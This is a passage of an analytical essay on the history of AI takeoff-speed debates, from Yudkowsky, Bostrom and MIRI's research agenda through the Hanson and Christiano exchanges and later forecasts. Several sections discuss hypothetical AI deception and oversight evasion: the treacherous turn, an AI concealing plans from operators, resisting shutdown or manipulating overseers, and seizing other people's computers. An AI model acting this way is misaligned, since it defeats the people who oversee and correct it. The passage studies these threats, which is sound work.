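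That same year, Yudkowsky published a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* and debated takeoff with Robin Hanson, an exchange later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In his draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) returns to the bridge example. No general method can predict what an arbitrary computer program will do, yet engineers make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, civil engineers can design a bridge that they can show will carry at least 30 tons without being able to predict how much every possible structure will hold. Yudkowsky compared AI researchers who expect friendly behaviour without knowing what would produce it to alchemists who expected to make gold. This argument for theory would apply at any speed of takeoff.

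Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky argued that if the first mind to cross some threshold of intelligence could decide everyone's future, people would need to get Friendly AI right only once and in one place. But they would have to do it on the first try, before anyone built an AI to a lower standard. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, and he made "The first AI must be Friendly" his working strategy. He still wanted a safety margin, so the strategy had to leave people no worse off if no sharp jump came. In that case, they could switch to making most AIs Friendly.

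### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made these ideas widely known. Burden and colleagues describe the 2014 book as the culmination of this period of work and note that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive.

In his book, Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for the kind of deception Yudkowsky had designed the flight recorder to catch, in which an AI cooperates only until it is strong enough to pursue its real goals. Bostrom imagines a period in which driverless cars and robots become safer as they become more intelligent. Developers conclude that more intelligence means more safety, test a much more capable system in confinement, see it behave well and let it out.

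Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows what this does to testing:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{passes})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{passes})}=\frac{P(\text{passes}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{passes}\mid\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

If a safe AI and an unsafe one are both certain to pass, the first fraction on the right is 1, so passing doesn't change the odds of safety, however many such tests are run. But this depends on the unsafe AI concealing itself almost perfectly. Suppose an unsafe AI fails 10% of tests and a safe one never fails. An unsafe AI then has only a 12% chance of passing 20 independent tests, so a clean record multiplies the odds of safety by about eight.

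The treacherous turn therefore supports premise 3 to the extent that AIs can conceal their aims before anyone catches one doing so, and it does not require a fast takeoff.

### What research did the assumption favour?

The institute continued to describe its purpose in terms of Good's intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's argument and says the institute aims to reduce the risk of such an explosion causing a catastrophe. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote that the explosion might come shortly after human-level AI.

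Research on goal stability follows most directly from the idea of a fast takeoff. If an AI rewrites itself many times in a few weeks, people have no time to inspect each version, so its goals have to survive every rewrite without human help. If each rewrite had a 0.1% chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they would survive 1,000 rewrites would be $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. This is a reason to look for something close to proof that a rewrite will preserve the goals.

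Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why proof is difficult here. Suppose an AI reasons in a formal system $T$ and wants to build a successor that acts only when $T$ proves the action safe. To approve the successor, the AI has to trust $T$'s proofs in general, which means accepting for every statement $\varphi$ that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if $T$ can prove this about some $\varphi$, it can prove $\varphi$ itself:

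$$T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \vdash \varphi$$

(Here $\vdash$ means "proves" and $\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$".) A system that trusted all its own proofs in this way would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The AI can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation is weaker than the last. MIRI's researchers looked for ways round this.

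In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's wider programme in a technical research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. One part, "highly reliable agent designs", covered how to build a system that dependably pursues the goals it has been given. It included work on self-modification and on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Standard decision theories have trouble even with simple cases that could arise for software, such as an agent deciding whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself. Each copy might reason that betrayal is the better choice whatever the other does, although both will make the same choice and would do better to cooperate.

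Soares and Fallenstein argued for theory mainly because success in tests may not carry over to the real world. They cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, tasked with producing an oscillator, used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed that solution. Because the stakes were so high, they wanted a formal understanding of why a system should behave well, in addition to extensive testing.

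Another part of the agenda, "error tolerance", was based on the assumption that early versions would contain mistakes. Burden and colleagues summarise work by Soares and colleagues on one problem in this area, an AI with a shutdown button. If the AI values being shut down less than carrying on, it will resist. If it values shutdown more, it will try to make its overseers press the button. If its designers balance the two values so that it is indifferent, it has an incentive to gamble and force a shutdown whenever the result is poor. The research aimed for an AI that lets people correct it, so even MIRI's most theoretical period included work on how to repair a flawed first design.

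The programme could also succeed only if there was a theory to find. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár ask in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, the way much of physics does. If they don't, a theory worked out in advance may explain little about the AI that people eventually build.

### Goertzel's objection

The institute had helped to fund the AI developer Ben Goertzel's OpenCog project in 2008, and for a time he held the title of Director of Research there. In October 2010 he criticised the institute's outlook in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He objected to what he called the "Scary Idea", that building advanced AI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, would very probably end the human race. He said he had never seen a clear written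 argument for it.

Goertzel reconstructed the argument from four claims: (1) a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly; (2) human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose them; (3) a hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level; and (4) a hard takeoff will probably end badly unless it starts from a provably friendly design. He found the first plausible and doubted the others. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but thought it very unlikely before some AI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual.

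He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real machine would rest on current physics, which might change, and it would need a precise mathematical definition of a goal such as "safety", which nobody has. He thought AIs would learn human values better by interacting with people.

Goertzel's alternative was to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their abilities. Researchers would use the results to develop a theory of both. Humanity would then decide what to do next, which could include pausing development.

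Goertzel anticipated the main reply, that an early system might take off and destroy everyone before the researchers had learned enough. Yudkowsky had given a reason for this worry in 2001, when he argued that the point at which takeoff becomes possible depends on computing power and on how well the AI can rewrite its code, both of which are unrelated to how much its makers have learned about making it friendly. The institute's defenders also replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values. They were less worried that good values would drift than that programmers would underestimate how complex those values are and so fail to put them in to begin with.

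The first reply counts against Goertzel's method only if weak systems can become overwhelming without much warning. If they can't, people would survive his experiments and he has the better case, because a theory informed by real systems is less likely to miss something important about them. His last step is weaker because it requires humanity to stop and choose at the right moment, and he admitted that people might instead rush to build a superhuman AI from the early systems. He also named Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea, though Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came much closer to it four years later.

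### Was the assumption the cause?

Goertzel wrote that the institute did no practical work on general AI because of the Scary Idea, and his former position there gives his account some weight. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is better evidence, because in it he links a first mover to the need to succeed on the first try as part of his own strategy.

But another possible explanation for the focus on theory is that researchers had nothing suitable to test. The commenter who answered Legg said in 2008 that there was "no meaningful science of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and Burden and colleagues date the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, to 2012. Theory needed few resources and was possible when realistic experiments were not. Burden and colleagues also note that the turn to decision theory mirrored a trend in AI research towards modelling systems as rational agents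 that maximise expected value. This trend could explain why MIRI's theory took the form it did, which a belief in fast takeoff does not.

The founders' backgrounds explain less of the move to theory. Yudkowsky was self-taught and Bostrom was a philosopher, so theory suited them both. But in 2001 Yudkowsky intended to lead a programming project, which he gave up when he moved to theory. He says he lost status among AI researchers by admitting he was not ready to write code.

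*Creating Friendly AI* is the best evidence against a simple causal story, because there the same assumptions about takeoff and the first version led to recorders, counters and plans to write code. The comparison isn't perfect, since Yudkowsky later called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, and Burden and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when the institute stopped trying to build AI. Still, the assumptions stayed the same while Yudkowsky came to believe that people understood very little about making an AI friendly. A fast takeoff would make that ignorance more dangerous, because people could not expect to learn by watching a powerful system fail.

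The lack of systems to test can't be the whole explanation either. By 2022 researchers had large language models to experiment on, yet Yudkowsky still insisted in *AGI Ruin* that alignment had to work on the first critical try.

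## What did the FOOM debate show about the time available to correct mistakes?

Hanson made the most detailed criticism of the belief in a fast takeoff in late 2008, when he and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Hanson expected machines to do most mental work eventually, and he thought the world economy might grow far faster as a result. Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson, unlike most critics of a fast, local rise in AI ability, objected to "local" rather than "fast".

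The dispute bears on the first two premises of the single-shot argument, that AI will improve faster than people can respond and that the first system to do so determines the outcome. Hanson mainly attacked the second, but the two are linked because an AI that starts small can overtake everyone quickly only if it grows much faster than the rest of the world combined. Hanson estimated that this would take about sixty doublings of ability in roughly a week, or one every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that he had a less extreme scenario in mind, in which people would spend some years pushing an AI up to a critical point, and from there it would need to improve by two to six orders of magnitude (7 to 20 doublings) to reach advanced nanotechnology.

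### Why Yudkowsky expected weeks or hours

Yudkowsky forecast that one AI would become far more intelligent than anything else on Earth over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". His main reason was recursion, meaning that an AI could improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements. Natural selection built the human brain, which then produced science and technology, but scientists have not gone back and redesigned the brain. If programmers asked an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and the AI itself used the old method, it could install the new one in its own code and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which gives compound growth, instead of spending it and receiving the same sum every year.

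A closed loop can also stall. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed up its own code once, perhaps by 50%, and then has nothing left to improve. Lenat's Eurisko made a few useful changes to its own rules and then stalled too. Yudkowsky thought self-improving systems would nearly always either stall like these or improve at a runaway pace. Growth at a pace comfortable for people would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, and he called this narrow possibility the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

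Yudkowsky also described several ways progress could jump. In a cascade, one development leads to the next, as farming led to cities, specialists and writing. An insight, such as calculus, makes a whole class of problems easier at once. A windfall of resources could also cause a jump. He imagined an AI improving so slowly that its plans would take fifty years to carry out. It then took over the poorly defended computers on the internet and, within minutes, had thousands of times as much hardware.

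Yudkowsky's historical evidence was the step from chimpanzee to human. The two lines separated only a few million years ago and their brains have nearly the same areas, yet only humans built a civilisation. He said that this "lightly suggests" a threshold, past which a small change in design produces a large jump in ability. Hanson thought humans pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they learned and build on it. On his explanation, the case is evidence for the power of sharing, but little evidence of what a lone mind can do by redesigning itself.

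Yudkowsky expected an AI's gains to stay local because the AI programs of 2008 had incompatible designs. Their developers shared raw data but almost never shared what a program had learned. Code changes that improved one program were of little use to another, and human brains could not adopt the improvements at all.

### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

Hanson opened with a thought experiment about UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

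His real-life example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had a skilled team and had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone. Yet the tools do not seem to have made the team especially productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

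Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had been too weak. Better tools made the engineers only slightly faster, so each round of improvement did little to speed up the next. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had given no measure of how strong a loop has to be. Without one, it is hard to tell in advance whether a given AI project resembles Engelbart's team or the runaway case.

Hanson thought Engelbart failed because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He later applied the same reasoning to cities. Someone with a brilliant theory of urban design could lay out a better street plan in the desert, but few people would leave New York for it, because most of a city's value comes from the people already there and the many details they have got right. He thought minds were similar, so a single AI in a basement would have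 to outdo everything the rest of the world was discovering and sharing.

He also listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead. The leader's margin grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if early wins bring in resources for later ones, or if the first to seize something valuable can defend it easily. It shrinks if information leaks, if competitors use common standards or need one another's products, or if they own shares in each other. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement, and expected it to outweigh the factors that spread gains among competitors.

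Hanson cited three events after which growth became much faster: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through neighbours copying them. The regions that industrialised first gained an advantage but did not take over the world. Hanson concluded that the gains had been shared more equally each time, mainly because information had become harder to contain. Three cases are not many, however, and Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the origins of life and human intelligence, where the newcomers took nearly everything.

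Hanson and Yudkowsky could not settle which comparison was right because they disagreed about method. In a post titled "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson argued that it is easy to invent theories about the distant future, so people should rely on ideas that have already proved useful on familiar problems. For AI, he meant the economics of growth. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have used this rule to foresee human intelligence before it existed, and Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence. Yudkowsky also pointed out that many theories can fit the same history and still make different predictions.

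### Who would be able to correct a mistake?

Yudkowsky wrote, "You can't count on warning, or time to react." He added that people could not rely on luck and later correction when one mistake might mean instant death. He also rejected testing as a solution because test conditions would differ from real ones. He thought that keeping an AI's goals intact through perhaps a billion changes to its code required new mathematics.

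Hanson thought developers had fairly strong incentives to stop their creations from rebelling. He saw the main danger as some project leaders overestimating their control over an AI. If every project took the problem seriously, leaders would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow development enough to follow what was happening. He asked Yudkowsky why monitoring an AI as it passed through near-human levels would reveal nothing useful about its values later.

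Hanson did not describe how developers would investigate and repair failures, but his picture has implications for that work. If many AIs improve together and none is much stronger than the rest, a failure in one is likely to be survivable, and other developers will probably hear about it. Common standards make it more likely that one developer's repair will work for another. A drawback Hanson did not mention here is that systems built to the same standards may fail in the same way, as even the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often did.

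A shared takeoff could still be too fast for present-day institutions. Hanson had predicted that the world economy might come to double every one to twelve months. If output doubled every year, the economy would grow about threefold during a 20-month review like that of the Boeing 737 MAX. If it doubled every month, the economy would grow about a millionfold, and the findings would describe an obsolete aircraft. This comparison overstates the problem because investigators with AI assistance would also work faster, but they would have to speed up roughly as much as everything else.

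Yudkowsky gave another reason why a shared takeoff might not save people. Even if AIs traded improvements freely, biological humans could not use those improvements and would fall behind all of the AIs. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, argued that a takeoff that begins with many participants could also end with one in control. He was discussing Hanson's preferred scenario, in which computer copies of human brains ("emulations") do most of the work. Owners could keep their wealth in such a world only if the copies were obedient enough to let themselves be deleted when they were no longer profitable. But anyone who could ensure that degree of obedience could also use an army of copies to take over the world.

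Towards the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky said that his core argument did not need a one-week takeoff and would also work with one lasting two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a project might stay secret for two years, which would be difficult but not unheard of. By this point in the debate, the time available to correct mistakes depended as much on when outsiders noticed the AI as on how fast it grew.

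### How quickly could the time run out?

An equation can illustrate why Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement about growth matters so much for correction. Let $I$ be an AI's ability, in units where it starts at 1, and let

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI^{k}$$

Here $c$ sets the initial speed, and $k$ describes how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. Suppose growth starts at 100% a year, so that $c = 1$ per year. If $k = 1$, ability grows exponentially. For any other $k$, the time needed to go from $I$ to $10I$ is

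$$T = \frac{I^{1-k}\left(1-10^{\,1-k}\right)}{c\,(k-1)}$$

| $k$ | First tenfold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 13.7 years | 43 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.1 | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 0.9 years | 33 days | 3.3 days |

With $k = 1$, ability grows about fivefold during a 20-month inquiry, whenever the inquiry begins. With $k = 2$, the time for correction shrinks as the stakes rise. The curve reaches infinity after exactly one year, so some limit must stop it first, and the time left before that point at any level is $1/I$ years. People who discover a serious fault when $I = 2$ have six months. At $I = 10$ they have about five weeks, and at $I = 100$ less than four days. They would also see little reason to hurry early on, because the first tenfold gain takes nearly eleven months.

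The row for $k = 1.1$ counts against Yudkowsky's keyhole. Growth with this exponent also runs away eventually, but a millionfold gain takes seven and a half years, and the last tenfold step takes about eight months. So a takeoff can last for years even if the feedback isn't exactly the right strength. However, the equation leaves out the cascades and windfalls that might make real progress jump, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving such equations.

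Hanson distrusted such equations for a different reason. Anyone can produce growth to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and ignoring the rest, including diminishing returns. In practice, dozens of factors change together and several form such loops, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He expected $k$ to stay near 1 for the world as a whole and saw no good reason to expect a much higher value inside one machine.

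### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the disagreement as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking an AI gets back when it spends its thinking on getting better at thinking. His opening illustration was the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team set off in Chicago in 1942 in a pile of uranium and graphite. Such a reaction dies away if each neutron leads, on average, to fewer than one neutron in the next round, and keeps growing if it leads to more than one.

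Fermi's pile reached a neutron multiplication factor of 1.0006 per round of fission, and its output doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough for the team to watch it climb for 28 minutes and shut it down. The growth was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the pile had reached 1.0006 on the immediate neutrons alone, according to Yudkowsky, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster, because each round would have been shorter.

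A constant multiplication per round gives exponential growth, or $k = 1$ in the equation above. Even if $k$ never rises above 1, people can run out of time if each round of improvement becomes very short. An AI that needs a new chip factory for its next improvement has to wait years, but Yudkowsky expected the dangerous AI to be one that could avoid this delay by rewriting its software, or by renting or stealing other people's computers. His argument suggests that the time people have depends on the slowest step an AI cannot avoid, such as building hardware or waiting for an experiment.

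Yudkowsky set out three possibilities. In the "intelligence fizzle", each improvement is much harder than the last, and even millions of copies of a great mathematician would achieve little more than one. In the "intelligence combustion", AIs take over a growing share of the world's work and economic growth accelerates smoothly. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. He accepted that this scenario would give people some chance to react. In the "intelligence explosion", one AI uses its gains to improve itself further, so quickly that people get no chance to react.

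Yudkowsky did not claim he could calculate which side was right. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict at which layer of uranium his pile would become self-sustaining, but nobody understood thinking nearly as well. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as explicit curves and check them against history, which could at least rule some of them out.

The pile is also a good example of safety engineering done before the first failure, although Yudkowsky used it to make a point about growth. The team moved a control rod out in small steps and checked the readings against Fermi's predictions at each one. Earlier the same day, an automatic safety rod had dropped in and stopped the reaction before it became self-sustaining. The team had known to install that rod without first seeing a meltdown. But they had a reliable theory of what they were controlling, and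 Yudkowsky noted that an AI, unlike a heap of uranium, might look for ways to push the rod back out.

### The rematch in 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. The motion concerned premise 2, because a takeoff could be very fast and still leave power widely spread.

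Much of the debate was about whether intelligence depends mainly on "architecture", the basic design of a mind, or on "content", the large store of knowledge and skills inside it. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers needed about ten more major insights, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. Hanson thought that a machine would mostly need content, and that a newcomer could not produce it alone in a few weeks.

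Hanson conceded that Yudkowsky's scenario had a small chance of being right and that somebody should work on it. He also described a case in which one team might suddenly get far ahead of the others. A computer copy of a brain is useless until it is almost perfect, when it can suddenly do everything the original could. If computing were already cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run many copies at high speed. Yudkowsky conceded that he would have to give up the FOOM scenario if nothing could produce knowledge much faster than people do.

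Before the debate the audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40, and afterwards it favoured Hanson's by 33 to 32. Both sides lost supporters to the undecided. Hanson counted the result as a win, but added that contrarians usually win such debates.

### Who predicted better?

Neither man set out to make a list of testable forecasts, but several of their claims can be compared with what followed.

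| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, Lenat's database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Systems that learn from data far surpassed it |
| Will brain emulations or AI come first? | Probably emulations | AI | AI |
| Will AI designs converge? | Yes, as with other technologies | They will stay too different to share much | Most leading models use one type of network, the transformer |
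| How much computing power will AI need? | Falling hardware costs drive most successes | A desktop computer might be enough for a human-level mind | Developers trained the leading models in huge data centres |
| Will one project pull far ahead? | Very unlikely | Likely | Several companies had models of similar ability |
| How general will the systems be? | They will build up breadth from a great deal of content | Human-like skill in one field needs a mind that can learn others | Single models worked across a wide range of fields |

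Hanson did better on the questions about how the industry would develop, and Yudkowsky did better on those about what kind of machine would succeed. Several of the verdicts are debatable, though, and the overall result depends on how much weight each question gets.

Yudkowsky's worst miss concerns computing power. In 2008 he guessed that a well-designed mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996, though he called this a very rough estimate. The deep learning boom began in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than before, and the computing power used for training has grown enormously since. His defenders can say that he was describing what an ideal design would need, and large training runs do not disprove that. Better algorithms have also greatly reduced the computing power needed for a given level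 of ability. But people's chances of noticing and stopping a dangerous project depend on how developers actually build AI. A project that fills a data centre is far harder to hide than one in a basement, and it cannot easily find a thousand times more hardware on other people's home computers. However, once training is finished, the same data centre can run many copies of the AI.

Hanson correctly predicted that designs would converge, and this supports his method of reasoning from the history of ordinary technologies such as cars. An improvement to the transformer can help with text, images and speech, and researchers can carry it from one company to another. But Yudkowsky was partly right about sharing, because two language models trained separately by different companies cannot simply merge what they know. Averaging two networks' internal settings can work, but usually only if both began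 from the same partly trained network. Developers can train one model on another's output, though they often start again from scratch. A method for fixing a fault can therefore spread quickly through the industry, but each developer still has to apply it to its own models and check that it worked.

The evidence on whether content or architecture matters more is mixed. Language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, supports Yudkowsky's view, because it surpassed the best human Go players without studying any human games. However, Go has fixed rules and lets a program practise against itself, unlike most real-world tasks. Yudkowsky had also said in 2011 that an AI might rapidly absorb human knowledge from the internet. He expected the AI to have a working mind before it started reading, whereas language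 models acquired most of their abilities by training on text.

Hanson's predictions were least accurate on generality. He admired Cyc because he thought people would have to build up a mind's knowledge piece by piece, and he doubted that any simple design could take in raw data and become broadly intelligent. By late 2026, the same model could write software, prove new theorems and answer medical questions, after training that consisted largely of predicting text. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI with human-like ability in biology research would be able to learn many other jobs too. He did not clearly predict that such simple training would produce such general AI, but the breadth of the models fits his view better than Hanson's.

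Yudkowsky also allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability without its being able to improve itself, though he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him. That is close to what happened up to the early 2020s. He ruled out programmers pushing an AI past very clever humans without its understanding its own workings or setting off an intelligence explosion. By late 2026 models exceeded most experts at some tasks and remained weaker at others, so it is unclear whether they had reached that level. They were also doing a growing share of AI research, and Yudkowsky expected the ability to do that research to trigger the fastest growth. The years before then gave developers many chances to correct mistakes, as Hanson would have expected, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens once AIs do most of the research themselves.

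The same caution applies to the close race between companies. Suppose one developer is six months behind another and copies nothing from it. If both follow the equation above with $k = 1$, the leader's ability is always about 1.6 times the follower's. With $k = 2$, the follower is still at 2 when the leader reaches 100. If growth accelerated, a gap that hardly matters at today's speed could become decisive unless information leaked quickly enough to close it.

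## How did slower takeoff forecasts bring testing and gradual release back?

After Hanson, the best-known defender of gradual progress was Paul Christiano, who was working on alignment at OpenAI when he published the essay *Takeoff speeds* in February 2018. Like Yudkowsky, he expected very powerful AI and worried that it would be misaligned, but they disagreed about the years before it arrived. Christiano thought weaker AI would already have transformed the world by then, giving researchers real systems to study and governments a reason to pay attention.

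### Christiano's doublings

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. That is about 3% growth a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year, which the world economy has never come near.

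So even a slow takeoff would be very fast. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the four-year, two-year and one-year doublings take seven years in total, and all later doublings fit into the eighth. Something would have to stop the growth before that year ended.

Christiano's main argument is that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would still have an enormous impact. If investors would pay for an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier they would probably have paid half as much for one that could only transform it, and profited in the meantime. He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that before any AI is great at improving AI, one that is mediocre at it will already have sped up research. He wasn't certain of this, and later put the chance of a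 fast takeoff, by his definition, at about 30%.

Astral Codex Ten explains that in a slow takeoff, people can test AIs slightly below human level and see how they respond, so they don't have to get everything right in advance. Christiano's forecast therefore counts against two premises of the single-shot argument, because a slow takeoff gives people more time (premise 1) and makes the last system they study more like the first dangerous one (premise 3).

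### How often does technology jump?

Christiano admitted that nuclear weapons were a big exception to his rule. AI Impacts, a research group, had been collecting such exceptions since 2015, and its report *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 technological trends. The researchers extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years of ordinary progress a new invention had skipped. For instance, explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. On an exponential curve through those rounded figures, that jump equals more than 5,000 years of progress.

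Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, and another five clearly put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. A further 48 seemed to produce jumps of at least ten years, but the trends were so noisy or short that those jumps may mean little. About a third of the trends contained one of the ten largest jumps, but Grace treats that share as an upper bound at best, because the researchers had picked many trends where somebody suspected a jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large jump in any given year.

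Several of the jumps came when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aircraft improved steadily after 1903 but did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could finally fly that far without stopping and crossed about four times faster than the best liners. Before that jump, engineers had sixteen years of shorter flights and crashes to learn from. For safety work, then, the question is whether earlier systems could fail in the ways that matter later, which can't be determined from the record for crossing an ocean.

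Less reassuringly, fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, people who have just been surprised by a jump should expect less time than usual before the next advance.

### Three years from useful to complete

The study covers how often progress jumps, but not how long an AI takeoff without jumps would last. Tom Davidson estimated this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find the automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year.

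Davidson measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation in the largest training run with the quality of the algorithms:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software quality} \times \frac{\text{computation}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

His best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In his detailed simulation, the transition took about 12 years with human investment alone, and about five when AI took over part of the research as it improved. He then ran the simulation many times with different assumptions and used his judgment to adjust the results for what the model left out.

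| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100%, simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after the 100% mark, because AI would by then multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. Astral Codex Ten compares this to Mount Everest, which has a continuous slope that you still would not want to ski down. Davidson's median takeoff is slow in the sense that it lasts for years, but he also gave a one-in-ten chance that takeoff would last less than four months. His model assumes that AI improves continuously with research effort, so it estimates how fast smooth progress would be and is not evidence that progress will be smooth.

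Both works date from before 2025, and AI has advanced considerably since then. Grace's study covered only two AI trends, chess and image labelling, and found no large jump in either. Davidson wrote when AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, and his median date for automating all of them was 2043, which now looks late. His model also leaves out training data and environments, and developers have since made large gains by training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. He expected AI research to be easier to automate than most work, and that has held up well. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents at OpenAI had taken over much of the troubleshooting that research teams used to hold office hours for. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

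Christiano's own test has not yet come out either way, since world output has doubled neither in four years nor in one.

### Why Christiano and Yudkowsky could hardly find a bet

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a long reply to Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, and the two then argued for several hours in an online chat. Yudkowsky granted that somebody could always look back and find a smooth curve leading up to a disaster, but he denied that anyone would have foreseen the disaster from that curve.

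One of his reasons was that regulation could keep an AI from driving cars for years after it was able to, so its abilities could grow a lot without raising economic output. He expected world economic growth to stay ordinary until everyone died. Another reason was a version of the treacherous turn, in which a small gain in ability completely changes an AI's behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would do nothing, because it would expect to be caught, but a slightly better AI that could hide everything would act.

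Yudkowsky also returned to his example of chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could bring a large gain in those abilities. He argued that AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would find most such gains early. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that a small change in design can open up many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He concluded that nobody knows whether AI developers will encounter partial versions of these abilities first.

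Christiano expected AI to double the speed of AI progress across the whole field at some point, then perhaps to double it again six months later and again three months after that. Yudkowsky objected, again using the nuclear pile as his example, that feedback loops don't build up that gradually. The record up to 2026 favours Christiano on this point. He predicted a middle stage in which AI does much of the research but still needs people to choose the direction and help it when it gets stuck. We don't yet know how long that stage will last.

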